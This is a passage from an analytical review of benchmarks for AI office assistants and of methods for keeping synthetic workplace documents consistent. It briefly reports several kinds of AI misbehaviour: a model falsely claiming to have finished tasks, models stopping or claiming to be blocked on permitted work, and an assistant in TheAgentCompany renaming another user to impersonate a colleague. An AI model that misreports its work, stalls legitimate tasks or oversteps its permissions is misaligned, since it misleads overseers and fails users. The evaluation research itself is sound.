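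Choosing the action was much easier. Among cases where a model identified the bottleneck but still failed on the action, it had picked the wrong one in only 9–11%. This is to be expected, since the prompt requires the other actions to be ones that certainly do not solve the problem, and most of those in the published example are unrelated to it. Pasternak and colleagues, however, describe them as plausible but less effective.

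Models had far more trouble with parameters. Among the failures in which the model chose the right action, 65–80% lacked critical parameters and 35–46% contained incorrect ones. Search failures may cause many of these errors. For example, an assistant that never found the document with the ticket number can choose to escalate the ticket but cannot specify which one.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest because much stronger models have appeared. On AutoBuddy-Bench, a later benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol discovered 99% of the outstanding tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the best end-to-end score, 0.70. But AutoBuddy-Bench's tasks come from requests in the employee's mail, chats and other records, while PROBE's bottlenecks usually have to be inferred. The higher scores therefore do not show how much newer models have improved on PROBE's problem.

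### How the design simplifies office work

Each PROBE workplace contains a single bottleneck. The manager in the valuation case has seven current priorities and contacts with various grievances, but only one problem counts as a correct answer. In a real office, the assistant would also have to decide whether the late report matters more than the client who disputes the fees. Pasternak and colleagues call the limit of one bottleneck per evidence document a simplifying assumption. The limit makes marking much easier, because a test with two real problems would need an agreed ranking of them.

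The assistant also knows that there is a problem, because it has to describe one in its answer. *ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark of proactive help in conversation, places PROBE closer to answering questions from multiple documents than to taking the initiative during a dialogue. The comparison is partly fair, because PROBE's assistant doesn't have to decide whether to look for a problem, though it still has to work out what the problem is.

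Every bottleneck ends with the choice of a single action. In an office, after the ticket was escalated, somebody would still have to convert the file, the manager would have to check that the conversion had not damaged the data, and the report would need finishing. If IT refused, the manager would need another plan. Pasternak and colleagues acknowledge that many real problems take several steps, each of which changes the situation, and they leave these to future work. Chen and colleagues criticise PROBE for judging the selected action without having the assistant do the work.

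The simulated workplace is frozen at one moment. The documents have dates, so the assistant can tell that the ticket is three days old, but nothing happens while it works, and it cannot wait until the afternoon to see whether IT replies. Timing matters a great deal for this kind of help because escalating the ticket after an hour would annoy people, and escalating it on Monday morning might be too late. Pasternak and colleagues acknowledge that their workplace profile never changes and that they have not solved the problem of when to act.

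*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants intervene at the right time. It stopped each of 400 everyday scenarios at several points, showed the assistant only what had happened so far, and allowed it to do nothing. Human annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models, and 61% of the responses they rejected came too early or went too far. The two models with the most acceptable responses, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5, held back in about 30% of cases. Qwen3.8-27B held back in only 0.4%, and annotators accepted 55% of its responses, compared with 73% for Gemini. Every PROBE test contains a problem that needs action, so PROBE cannot detect when an assistant intervenes in cases where it should hold back.

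PROBE's distractors may sound urgent, but the prompts forbid evidence of any bottleneck and steer the generator model towards routine subjects. Otherwise, a distractor could contain a second real problem, and an assistant that correctly reported it would get zero. Real mailboxes, by contrast, are full of problems that are already solved or belong to somebody else.

The drawback is that PROBE leaves out the material most likely to mislead an assistant. The models that Chen and colleagues tested on AutoBuddy-Bench raised 1,663 false alarms in total. In 60% of them, the assistant reopened a request that somebody had already answered, and in 28% it took on a request addressed to a colleague. Only 13% rested on background material alone, which is the closest equivalent to PROBE's distractors. These shares depend partly on how much of each kind of material the workplaces contained, but they suggest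 that routine mail is a fairly weak test of judgement.

A generator could add harder distractors while keeping only one correct answer. In the valuation case, it could add an exchange from the previous month in which the same firm sent another file in SAS format and IT converted it within a day. The assistant would then have to work out which of the two tickets was still open.

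## Keeping names, dates and facts consistent across hundreds of documents

Suppose a software company's payment service fails on Monday 8 June and recovers on Wednesday 10 June. The company credits customers with 2% of their monthly fee for each calendar day of an outage after the first, so a customer who pays $5,000 a month should get $200. (The rule and the amounts come from an example by Flynt.) A generator model writes the incident ticket and mistakenly gives 10 June as the start date. Its next prompt contains the ticket, so it repeats the date in an apology to the customer. It then writes the invoice from these two documents, and because they describe a one-day outage, it gives no credit.

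The three documents agree, but they are all wrong. An assistant that reads them carefully will conclude that the company owes the customer nothing, and a grader with the original facts will mark that answer incorrect.

Flynt calls this way of writing documents "chaining" and its typical failure, in which the first error spreads to later documents, "consistent hallucination". Writing each document separately prevents that spread, but the model can then make a different error in each one. Even a model that can read hundreds of documents at once can't tell which of two conflicting documents is right.

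Developers have tried several remedies, which differ mainly in who or what decides the facts.

| System | What decides a fact | What the language model still does |
|---|---|---|
| WinSyn | A plan that exists before any email does | Writes the plan and the emails |
| Synthetic Computers | The earlier files that a new file draws on | Plans and writes the files |
| OrgForge | A program that simulates the company | Proposes events and writes the text |
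| AutoBuddy-Bench | A program that calculates outcomes from dated records | Expands the company description and writes documents |
| MMEnterprise-Bench | A script of events, built on a real publication | Writes the script and the messages |

### Planning from the top down

WinSyn, the email generator of Sutradhar and colleagues, starts with a seed document, a short account of the main events over several months. Two of their four datasets start from newsletters that a language model wrote. The others start from a post on the engineering blog of Stripe, a payments company, and from the October 2025 release notes of VS Code, a program for writing software. The generator model expands the seed in stages:

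1. **Company.** The employees, their roles and the reporting lines.
2. **Epics.** Five to ten large pieces of work, with dates, staff and a record of which ones depend on which.
3. **Tasks.** Five to ten smaller jobs within each epic, again with dates, staff and dependencies.
4. **Daily diaries.** For each task and working day, what each person did, what got in the way, who solved it and who worked together.
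5. **Questions and answers.** The test items, which the model writes from the diaries.
6. **Emails.** One thread for each task.

The model writes the first epic, then the middle ones, then the last, because a single prompt for all of them merged the project into one phase. Each task lists the files it must deliver, and a program can check that earlier tasks produce everything a later task needs.

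A published example from the VS Code dataset shows how a fact passes down the stages. One epic, from 18 to 29 August 2025, covers a new view for managing coding sessions. One of its tasks is to build the view and the settings for its position on the screen. In the diary, the engineer on the task finds the rules for an optional compact layout ambiguous, and a colleague decides that this layout must still group sessions by source. In the emails, the engineer sets out the plan at 10:17 on 22 August, and the colleague replies with the decision at 11:06. Each email stores a pointer to the diary entry it is based on.

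The order of the last two stages, answers before emails, matters most. If the emails came first, a person or model would have to read them all to find the correct answers. That is the same job the assistant has to do, so a model could make the same mistakes. Sutradhar and colleagues call this a circularity problem. In WinSyn, the model writes each answer from a small set of diary entries already known to be relevant. A second model looks for unsupported claims, and the pipeline discards the question if repeated attempts to answer it fail. The emails may then add detail but may not change the accepted answers.

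When the model writes a day's emails, its prompt includes fixed answers that the emails must not contradict. The published rule selects only answers to questions that someone assigned to the task will later ask about the same epic. It may not cover a director's question about the whole project, in which case the emails and the answer agree only because both come from the same diaries.

The seed document causes another problem because it describes how events turn out. A newsletter might report that a migration finished in October and cut costs by a fifth. With this text in its prompt, the model may have employees mention the saving at the planning meeting in July, before anyone could have known about it. Sutradhar and colleagues call such errors future leaks. A leak can also give an assistant the answer to a question months too early.

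To prevent leaks, the pipeline labels passages in the seed that describe later events. The task prompt lets the model use these passages to understand where the work is heading, but not quote or paraphrase them or treat their results as known. A model then reviews the labels, and a program corrects them. Withholding the passages would be safer, but the model would have to plan the early work without knowing its purpose.

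A language model still generates WinSyn's facts, so their consistency depends on the checks between stages. Sutradhar and colleagues say that even the best models made subtle and obvious mistakes when following instructions, and that designing the checks took substantial effort. They do not report how many contradictions remain in the finished emails.

### Writing files in order of dependence

Synthetic Computers, a system by Ge and colleagues, includes a graph of the links between files in its file plan. A link can mean that one file cites another, draws data from it, replaces it as a newer version or comes out of the same archive. The system writes files with no predecessors first, then writes each later file with its predecessors available as context. Where the graph allows either order, the system writes the file with the earlier date first.

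On the invented financial adviser's computer, the chain of files begins with a PDF of Vanguard's return projections, dated 10 January 2025. The system tries to download public files like this one, and a model writes a substitute if the download fails. A workbook dated 15 January compiles the projections from the PDF. A comparison of seven mixes of shares and bonds, dated 15 September, uses that workbook and a file of interest rates.

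This is a selective form of chaining. The model receives only the few files that matter rather than the whole history, so it is less likely to take a figure from the wrong place. But if it copies a return incorrectly into the January workbook, the September comparison will contain the same error.

The method also depends on the graph being complete. In the published excerpt, a draft investment model from February includes expected returns but has no recorded source. Its July revision adds mid-year projections and interest-rate data, but its only recorded source is the February draft. If the full graph has the same gaps, the language model must find those figures elsewhere or make them up.

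### Letting a program own the facts

In OrgForge, Flynt has an ordinary program decide the facts and has language models write about them. Flynt defines the system as the tuple M = (S, P, V, E).

| Symbol | Part | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| S | State | Everything that can change, such as open incidents, tickets, customer accounts, system health (0 to 100) and team morale (0 to 1) |
| P | Planners | Language models that propose each department's events for the day |
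| V | Validator | A program that accepts or rejects each proposal |
| E | Event log | A permanent record of what happened, to which the program can only add |

The validator is a function V: ProposedEvent × S × E → {0, 1}, where 1 means that the event may go ahead. It makes five checks:

- Everyone involved must exist.
- A new type of event must lead to a known type of document.
- There can be no celebration while system health is below 40.
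- Events of the same kind must be a minimum time apart.
- An event to raise morale can happen only if morale is 0.6 or lower.

The first check prevents a clear error. The last three are based on one designer's idea of what is plausible in an office, but some managers do hold parties during a crisis.

After the validator accepts an event, the program records it in the log and puts the relevant facts into the prompt for each document. The prompt for an incident summary, for example, contains the incident's cause, the affected systems and the people who handled it.

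Under this arrangement, the program would log the payment failure on 8 June before any model wrote about it. A model could still write 10 June in the ticket, but the prompt for the apology would take the date from the log, and the program would calculate the invoice from the logged start and end times. Those times span three calendar days, two of them after the first, so the credit would be $5,000 × 0.02 × 2 = $200. The wrong date would stay in one document, where a comparison with the log could find it. The error could still spread within the ticket, because the prompt for a ticket update includes recent comments.

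OrgForge also gives every employee a separate clock. When people work alone, the program moves each clock forward independently. When they interact, it first sets all their clocks to the latest time among them. If Ana's clock is at 10:40 and Ben's is at 11:15 when she sends him a question, both clocks move to 11:15, so Ben can't answer before Ana has asked.

The clocks ensure that a reply is dated after the message that prompted it, but someone has to specify which event prompts which document. In Flynt's example, an outage lasts from day 8 until late on day 10, but the report on its causes is dated day 9, even though such reports are normally written after an incident ends. This may be an error in the paper rather than the software.

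Language models make some of the decisions recorded in the log, so Flynt overstates the separation between model and program when it says that no field comes from a language model. When a model reviews a colleague's code, it fills in a field with "approved" or "changes requested", and the program acts on that field. A model also judges whether a customer's reply moves a sale forward. The program makes these decisions official and keeps later events consistent with them.

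The written review can also contradict the field. If the text is full of praise but the field is set to request changes, OrgForge goes by the field. The log is then consistent, but an assistant that reads only the review will reach the wrong conclusion. A reliable hidden record is of limited use for grading if the documents don't reflect it, so Flynt also measured how closely the documents match the record.

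### Flynt's test of ten incidents

Flynt compared three ways of writing about an incident, with ten incidents for each. OrgForge averaged 19.5 documents per incident, including tickets, chat threads and reports. The two baselines each produced five documents from a written brief. In the chained baseline, the model had all previous documents in its context, while in the parallel baseline it wrote each document separately.

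The main measure, fidelity, combines three scores between 0 and 1:

fidelity = 0.35 × entities + 0.45 × entailment + 0.20 × numbers

The entity score is the share of the recorded names and identifiers that appear in the document. For entailment, a small language model judges whether the document supports sentences that state the facts. The number score measures whether figures are within 15% of the recorded values.

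| | OrgForge | Chained | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | The incident's entry in the event log | The brief | The brief |
| Fidelity (with 95% confidence interval) | 0.9962 ± 0.0038 | 0.5396 ± 0.0625 | 0.5315 ± 0.0730 |
| Entity agreement | 0.992 | 0.850 | 0.647 |

OrgForge's fidelity was 0.46 higher than either baseline's. Chaining raised the documents' agreement with each other about names and systems by 0.20 but hardly changed their fidelity. Flynt concludes that chaining spreads invented facts without correcting them.

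That explanation is plausible, but the test does not count invented facts. Its entity and entailment scores also fall when a document leaves something out. A short chat message that named half the people, supported 40% of the fact sentences and got every number right would score about 0.55, close to the baselines, even if it contained no false statements. Some of the gap may therefore come from omissions, which are normal in office documents.

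The comparison has other weaknesses:

- **Different yardsticks.** Flynt scores OrgForge against its own log and the baselines against the brief. Entity agreement even has two definitions: for OrgForge, the share of mentions that match the log, and for the baselines, the overlap between pairs of documents. The 0.992 and the 0.850 are therefore not comparable.
- **No test of time order.** Flynt leaves it out because the log makes violations detectable. The results therefore do not show whether dates in the text are in a sensible order.
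- **Loose numbers.** With a tolerance of 15%, a document could describe a 62-hour outage as lasting 54 or 70 hours and still count as correct.
- **Missing document types.** The breakdown by component covers tickets, code reviews and wiki pages, but not chat threads, the most common kind of document in OrgForge.

Ten incidents are also too few to rule out a moderate benefit from chaining, because the two baselines have wide confidence intervals. Flynt designed the system, the baselines and the measures, so an independent test on another kind of company would be more useful than more incidents from the same company.

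The most useful comparison to add would be a model given OrgForge's exact list of facts for every document but no simulator. If that model also scored close to 1, the improvement would come from the prompts, and a researcher who needed only a few documents could skip the simulation. The test does show that models nearly always include facts that the prompt states explicitly, which is encouraging for any design that keeps a hidden record.

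### Calculating the right answer from dated records

Chen and colleagues' AutoBuddy-Bench uses the program to work out the correct answers as well as to record facts. Eight of its 22 stages generate events and answers, and three stages run twice because they need results from later ones. For example, the generator can't create the events behind a headcount review until the payroll stage has produced the wage figures.

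The stages build a temporal graph, a network of people, projects, records and events in which each fact has a period of validity. The program can query the graph for any date and select only the facts that were true on that date, so later facts are less likely to leak into earlier documents.

Chen and colleagues use three training runs at an AI laboratory to show how to calculate answers. Each run produces a version of a model, and its loss measures that version's prediction errors, so lower is better. The laboratory lets staff compare runs only if the runs used the same training data. An engineer must decide which run to promote. The figures below are invented but follow the pattern of Chen and colleagues' example.

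| Run | Training data | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 billion words | 2.31 |
| B | 140 billion words | 2.24 |
| C | 100 billion words | 2.38 |

Run B has the lowest loss, but it had more data, so its lower loss may not come from the change the engineers wanted to test. The program first keeps the comparable runs, A and C, then picks A, which has the lower loss. A language model that wrote the answer key from the table might easily choose B. The assistant receives the runs and the request, but not the calculated answer.

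A calculated answer can still be wrong if the rule behind it is flawed. A ban on comparing A with B doesn't determine which is better, so A is the right choice only if the laboratory treats the smaller dataset as its standard. A human expert would still need to check that the rule and the request make this clear.

Language models still write the documents in AutoBuddy-Bench. The program links each document a task refers to with an exact version and the data behind it, and rejects the whole build if any link fails. A working link shows that the data exists, but not that the model copied it correctly. Before testing any assistant, the program also checks that every task has a required output and that every request states the details the answer depends on, such as the recipients.

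Requests can seem to conflict even when the facts behind them are consistent. On 9 September in the simulated company, one employee sends a coworker two instructions. An email asks for every unsent invoice of 1,500 or more to go out, whatever its due date. A chat message asks for unsent invoices past their due date to go out, whatever the amount. Chen and colleagues count these as separate tasks, each with its own correct outcome. GPT-6 Luna treated them as conflicting versions of one instruction and asked which applied, as many human employees would have, but it got no marks for either task.

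### Controlling the words in a message

*MMEnterprise-Bench* describes a narrower control for individual chat messages. A generator model first plans a week of events, such as sharing a result or correcting an error, around the figures in a real paper or report. The prompt for each event's chat message can then list values the text must contain, with the same digits and unit, and values it must not contain.

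The second list is for information that exists only in an attached image or a private channel. If a colleague repeated a number from the image in the public chat, an assistant could answer without opening the image. In the payment example, the first message about the outage would have to contain "8 June" and could not contain "$200", since nobody had calculated the credit yet.

A program could enforce such lists with a text search, but the search would miss a correct value attached to the wrong fact, such as a message that gave 8 June as the day the service recovered. The published checks for chat messages only confirm that each planned event has exactly one message, with the right sender and time. When a check fails, the model tries again with a list of all the errors found so far, because fixing one error can bring back an earlier one.

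### The cost of tighter control

WinSyn's planning requires a great deal of computation. Each of the four datasets contains 127 to 181 emails and took 5,284 to 8,188 language model calls, or roughly 29 to 64 per email. According to Sutradhar and colleagues, the computation grows in proportion to the length of the project but roughly with the square of the number of employees, epics and tasks. Doubling all three would therefore take about four times as much computation.

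Controlling the facts can also make the prose stiff, since a message that must contain three exact figures will often sound like a report. *MMEnterprise-Bench* has a model review the busier days of chat for naturalness and look for conversations that read like "a script reading numbers aloud". A low score triggers one rewrite.

The simulated workplace may become too tidy. WinSyn rejected letting simulated employees act freely because they might stray from their goals, but real employees do this too. Each WinSyn epic ends with a closing task, and each task has one email thread. In real companies, projects can end without an announcement, and discussion of one task can spread over several threads. Sutradhar and colleagues suggest that combining planning with free simulation might be more realistic, but they have not tried it.

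OrgForge's fidelity score raises a similar concern. A perfect score would mean that every document contained the correct cause of the incident, including those written in the first hour, when the engineers would probably still be guessing. An assistant could then trust whatever it read first, whereas real incident records contain wrong diagnoses, outdated figures and confident messages from people who were mistaken.

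Developers can keep errors in the documents and still know the correct answer if they plan the errors in advance. In MMEnterprise-Bench, the script for a mistake specifies the wrong value, who introduces it, who notices it and when somebody corrects it. The old records stay in the workspace, so when a deadline moves from 1 September at 20:00 to 2 September at 18:00, both times remain in the chat and a question can ask for either. WinSyn adds threads in which an employee makes a false statement and later corrects it. In Synthetic Computers, a client's account summary lists international investments at 18%, but the individual holdings add up to 16.3%, and the assistant has to notice the difference.

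The scripted mistakes in *MMEnterprise-Bench* and WinSyn are still neater than real mistakes, because somebody always notices and corrects the scripted ones. A generator could leave some uncorrected and record in the hidden log that nobody noticed. In the payment example, the wrong date in the ticket would then be a deliberate part of the test, and the assistant would have to work out the correct date from the apology and the invoice.

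## Giving the assistant tools, colleagues and a workspace it can change

In PROBE, the assistant chooses an action but doesn't carry it out. To test whether an assistant can also do the work, researchers put the documents inside working software, with mail in a mailbox, files in folders and invoices in an accounting system. The assistant can then send an email or an invoice, and a program can check the result.

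### One employee's workspace on one day

AutoBuddy-Bench, the benchmark in which Chen and colleagues calculate correct answers from dated company records, gives the assistant three groups of tools.

| Group | What the tools do | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Search and send mail, read and write chat, list meetings, create and share files | Write a review of a report and share it with its readers |
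| Research | List training runs, read logs, restart failed computing jobs | Report which jobs failed and why |
| Business systems | Change support tickets, sales contacts, invoices and staff records | Send the invoices that a stated rule selects |

Each test covers one employee on one date, which Chen and colleagues call an actor-day. A program builds the mailbox, chats, calendar, files and business records that the employee would have on that date. The employee's outstanding tasks are mixed in with answered requests, messages meant for colleagues and background material.

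The 120 tasks come from 94 actor-days between March and September 2026. Of these tasks, 54 require the employee to write or update a document, and 49 require changes to business records. The other 17 are research tasks and headcount reviews.

### Access rights

An assistant that acts for an employee must keep to that employee's permissions, as the survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) points out. Permissions also affect whether a test is fair. A task is impossible if the evidence is in a folder that the employee can't open. Giving the assistant access to everyone's folders makes the task easier than the real job, and the test then can't detect a breach of confidentiality.

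In *Can LLMs Help You at Work?*, Vishwakarma, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built EnterpriseBench, a simulated company with layers of access control and 500 tasks in software engineering, human resources, finance and administration. The best model they tested completed 41.8% of the tasks. This figure combines all causes of failure, so it doesn't show how often permissions were the obstacle. Planning was clearly one obstacle, because in one set-up the score of OpenAI's o1-mini rose from 0.38 to 0.62 when they gave it a correct plan for each task.

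*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes more detailed rules for its simulated organisations. An assistant gets a writable copy of its own employee's files and a read-only company folder, which contains only what that employee may see. Other people's private folders are absent, and managers don't automatically get access to their subordinates' files. Saving a draft, accepting it and sharing it are separate steps, so colleagues can't see unfinished work by accident.

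### Comparing the workspace before and after

AutoBuddy-Bench first tests discovery, in which the assistant must list the employee's outstanding tasks. The assistant can read the workspace but not change it. A program counts a task as found if the assistant cites the message that requested it.

The assistant then carries out each task it found, in a new session with permission to make changes. The program compares the workspace before and after the session. An email counts only if it reached the recipients' mailboxes, and a document counts only if its text or audience changed. For a business task, every record named in the answer key must end in the right state, no unrelated record may change, and the person who made the request must receive a confirmation email.

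The comparison shows when an assistant claims to have finished a task but has not. GPT-5.4 mini made this false claim in 27.5% of the tasks it attempted. A grader that read only the assistant's final message could have missed these cases.

In one research task, for example, a chat message asked which computing jobs in an experiment had failed and why, and said the sender had received no email about it. Over 20 tool calls, Claude Opus 5.5 read the chat, listed the five jobs, found that one had run out of memory and another had exceeded its time limit, and emailed the sender. The grading program found the correct facts in the right mailbox and gave full marks.

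GPT-5.6 Sol found the same two failures and gave the same reasons, but replied in the chat. Because the program checked for an email and marked pass or fail, this reply got zero, the same as no reply. The request did hint at email, so the assistant made a mistake, but the sender would still have had the answer.

Document tasks allow partial credit:

score = 0.5 × content + 0.2 × completion + 0.2 × evidence + 0.1 × answer status

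The content score is the share of required facts in the delivered text, and the evidence score is the share of relevant records that the assistant read. An assistant that reads every relevant record but writes nothing can therefore score 0.2.

A workspace that the assistant can change also makes grading harder. An employee's tasks run one after another in the same workspace, so one task can alter records that another depends on. Chen and colleagues had to exclude up to seven business tasks per run for this reason. Gruenbaum and colleagues avoid the problem by making their generated company's data read-only, but this means they can't test whether an assistant updates a record correctly.

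False alarms don't lower the final score, because the assistant carries out only tasks that match the answer key. Grok 4.7 came fourth even though it listed an average of 68 already answered requests per run as open. In a real office, it might have sent dozens of people something they already had.

### Where models lose credit

Chen and colleagues ran each of 17 models three times on the same 120 tasks with the same surrounding software. The end-to-end score is the average mark over all gradable tasks, counting any task the assistant never found as zero. Scores ranged from 0.234 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.698 for Claude Opus 5.5.

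| Models | End-to-end score | Tasks missed per run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.7, GPT-5.5 | 0.63–0.70 | 3–9 | Errors while doing the task, especially in business systems |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.43–0.52 | 10–23 | Finding a task but not carrying it out |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.23–0.30 | 32–60 | Never finding the task |

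Missed tasks account for 41–65% of the credit lost by the three weakest models. The middle group finds most tasks but makes the required kind of change, such as sending an email, in only 72–78% of those it attempts. The five strongest models do so in 83–92%. They lose credit mainly by producing wrong or incomplete content, stopping to ask a question, or acting on the wrong person or record. They average 0.45–0.56 on business tasks, compared with 0.67–0.75 on collaboration tasks.

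The two GPT-6 models do not fit this pattern. GPT-6.1 Sol found more tasks than any other model but came seventh overall, with a score of 0.541, because it stopped to ask or reported that it was blocked in 41% of the tasks it attempted. GPT-6 Luna did so in 55%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 7%. Whether the GPT-6 models are really worse assistants depends on whether their questions were reasonable.

### Two invoice requests on the same day

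GPT-6 Luna's failure with the two invoice requests is a good test of this. The email of 9 September asked for unsent invoices of 1,500 or more, whatever their due date, and the chat message that day asked for those past their due date. Three invented invoices show how the rules interact:

| Invoice | Amount | Due date | Email | Chat message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 1 September | Send | Send |
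| B | 2,000 | 1 October | Send | Not mentioned |
| C | 400 | 1 September | Not mentioned | Send |

Read literally, the requests don't conflict, because neither prohibits sending anything and the employee can satisfy both by sending all three invoices. The instructions for finding tasks also barred the assistant from dropping a direct request just because it looked like a duplicate.

But a careful employee might well ask. The email says due dates don't matter, while the chat message depends on them, so one could easily be a correction of the other. An invoice is also hard to take back once a customer has it, and asking a colleague usually takes a few minutes.

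GPT-6 Luna searched for a clarification and looked up 13 invoices before asking which rule applied. The question was reasonable, but stopping there was not entirely reasonable, because both rules required sending any invoice like A. The model could have sent those invoices while waiting for an answer, but it sent nothing.

Asking a question sets the assistant back far more in the benchmark than it would in an office. Chen and colleagues describe no simulated colleague who could answer, and the assistant gets one attempt at each task, so asking ends its work on that task.

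Part of the measured failure therefore comes from the generator. In business systems, 28.9% of attempts ended with a question or a report of being blocked, and Chen and colleagues explain that two requests on one day often concern the same account. Their acceptance check tests whether each request is complete, but two complete requests can still be confusing together. The published figures do not show how many of these questions came from such pairs.

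Some of the questions were clearly unnecessary. In three tasks about summarising a list of risks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked for more material in every run, while Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks in all nine attempts.

How the test treats questions could change the ranking. Stopping to ask accounts for 71% of the credit that GPT-6.1 Sol lost. If someone had answered every question and the model had then done everything correctly, its score would have risen from 0.54 to about 0.87. Under the same assumption, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored at most about 0.83. The true effect is probably much smaller, since models also make mistakes after getting an answer.

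The simplest fix would be to add a few words to the second request, such as "as well as the ones I emailed about". A more general solution is to include someone in the workplace who can answer the assistant's questions.

### Colleagues who reply

*The Agent Company* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) describes a simulated software firm where the assistant can reach its colleagues through a chat program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays all the colleagues, using a short prompt for each role and a profile with a name, job, responsibilities and projects.

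Some colleagues also know things that the assistant needs and can't find in the files. In one task, the assistant has to arrange a meeting between two employees and must ask both when they are free. One is available on Wednesday and Thursday, the other only on Thursday. In another task, it fills in a tax form and has to ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions.

Human authors wrote the 175 tasks, which took about 3,000 hours. Each task has checkpoints worth a number of points, and the score rewards finishing:

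score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint is passed, otherwise 0)

An assistant that earns four of eight points gets 0.25, not 0.5.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result in the paper, completing 30.3% of the tasks. This is an early result from a 2025 model and is weak evidence of how current assistants perform. Gemini completed 29.1% of the chat tasks, about the same as its overall rate, although Xu and colleagues concluded from low scores on these tasks that the models lacked communication skills. Gemini completed only 12.9% of the tasks that used the firm's online office software.

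Xu and colleagues examined the 41 tasks with simulated colleagues in an early version and found only one conversation in which the colleague caused a problem. Their example of an assistant's poor social skills may include a second. A colleague named Alex tells the assistant to introduce itself to Chen Xinyi, who is "on our frontend team". The assistant treats the task as finished and never contacts Chen, which is a real failure. But the published staff list has Chen as human resources manager, so Alex made up the frontend role unless the task used a different profile.

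A simulated colleague can thus introduce the contradictions that a hidden record is meant to prevent during the test itself, after the documents have all been checked. Giving each colleague the relevant facts from the record would reduce this risk. A program could also compare the replies with the record afterwards.

Assistants can also abuse their ability to change the workspace. In TheAgentCompany, one assistant could not find the person it needed to ask, so it gave another user that person's name.

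### Tasks that grow out of earlier work

Task designers decided what needed doing in TheAgentCompany, whereas in OfficeTown new tasks arise from earlier work. A generator model turns a short description into an organisation with roles, reporting lines and some initial files. Language models then play the professionals, who hold meetings, send mail and chat messages, delegate jobs to assistants and review the results. An accepted spreadsheet can become the input to a colleague's forecast, and a question left open in one project can lead to a request weeks later.

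Wei and colleagues ran one such organisation, a financial modelling firm of 12 professionals, for 181 simulated days, during which its files grew from 27 to 497. The simulated clock slows down when unfinished work piles up, which gives the professionals time to catch up that real ones often lack.

To make a test, the researchers choose a request and save a copy of the material available to the responsible professional when the work was assigned. The assistant under test works on this copy. The simulated organisation does not keep running during the test, so its professionals supply a believable history, but the assistant cannot talk to them.

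The resulting benchmark has 406 tasks from 23 organisations. An assistant passes a task only if it meets every required criterion that applies. GPT-6 Astra passed 74.4% of the tasks, Grok 4.7 58.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 50.7%.

With this method, tasks arise more naturally than in AutoBuddy-Bench, but their answers are less certain. AutoBuddy-Bench calculates outcomes from records and rules, whereas a language model drafts OfficeTown's marking criteria from the request and its source material. Another model reviews the criteria, and 71 human experts gave feedback during construction. If a simulated reviewer accepted a mistake in March, it could become part of the evidence for a task in May, and the organisation has no calculated record to check it against.

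### Tasks that overlap

Real employees rarely finish one job before the next arrives. *CORPGEN* (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants under this condition by joining existing office-software tasks into a single session of up to six hours. The paper's "digital employees" are the assistants under test, not simulated colleagues. They can write to each other, but the paper leaves evaluating this to future work.

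| Assistant without CORPGEN's additions | About 12 tasks | 46 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| UFO2 | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview | 16.7% | 8.7% |
| The same model with a hierarchical structure | 25.0% | 14.1% |

Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* reports the fall from 16.7% to 8.7% as the result for all three systems, but only the second system had that result.

All three declined, which supports the idea that a heavier load makes assistants less reliable. But the counts are small, since 16.7% is two tasks out of 12 and 8.7% is four out of 46. The smaller sets were also samples of the full set, so a few easy tasks could have noticeably changed the scores.

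The same three systems completed 8.7–17.4% of the 46 tasks when they were also given planning, memory and stored examples of successful work. Joining separate tasks doesn't by itself make one depend on another, though Jaye and colleagues describe their sessions as full of dependencies between tasks. The overlapping invoice requests in AutoBuddy-Bench are closer to such dependencies, even though the generator handled them awkwardly.

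### How simulated people differ from real ones

Two studies from 2026 compare people played by language models with real people. Both use τ-bench, a test in which an assistant serves customers of a shop or an airline, so the people in these studies are customers, not co-workers.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks and gave the same role to 31 language models. The assistant, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers.

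The simulated customers were easier to serve. They gave more details at the start, while people often gave too little and expected the assistant to ask. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. People were also more likely to blame the assistant when a conversation went badly.

More capable models were not reliably more lifelike. When Zhou and colleagues used their findings to rewrite one model's prompt to ask for realistic behaviour, some of the model's habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

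In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. They also ran all 115 shopping tasks with four models as the customer. Changing only the simulated customer moved the assistant's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. A difference of that size could easily be mistaken for an improvement in the assistant.

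In this study, simulation made some tasks look harder and others look easier. On tasks where the assistant had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans. Chance explains some of this, because there were only three tasks at each level and the researchers sorted them using five simulated runs each. The assistant may have failed all five runs of a task through bad luck.

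The gap also varied between groups. The assistant succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulated customers matched the second group less closely. A simulated workplace would hide such differences if every colleague wrote like the same language model.

Zhou and colleagues also found a problem with grading by the final state of the records. Human customers considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. Customers can't see the database, so they may have missed real errors, and some τ-bench tasks have known faults. Even so, the disagreement is large enough that a correct change to a record is weak evidence that the customer was satisfied.

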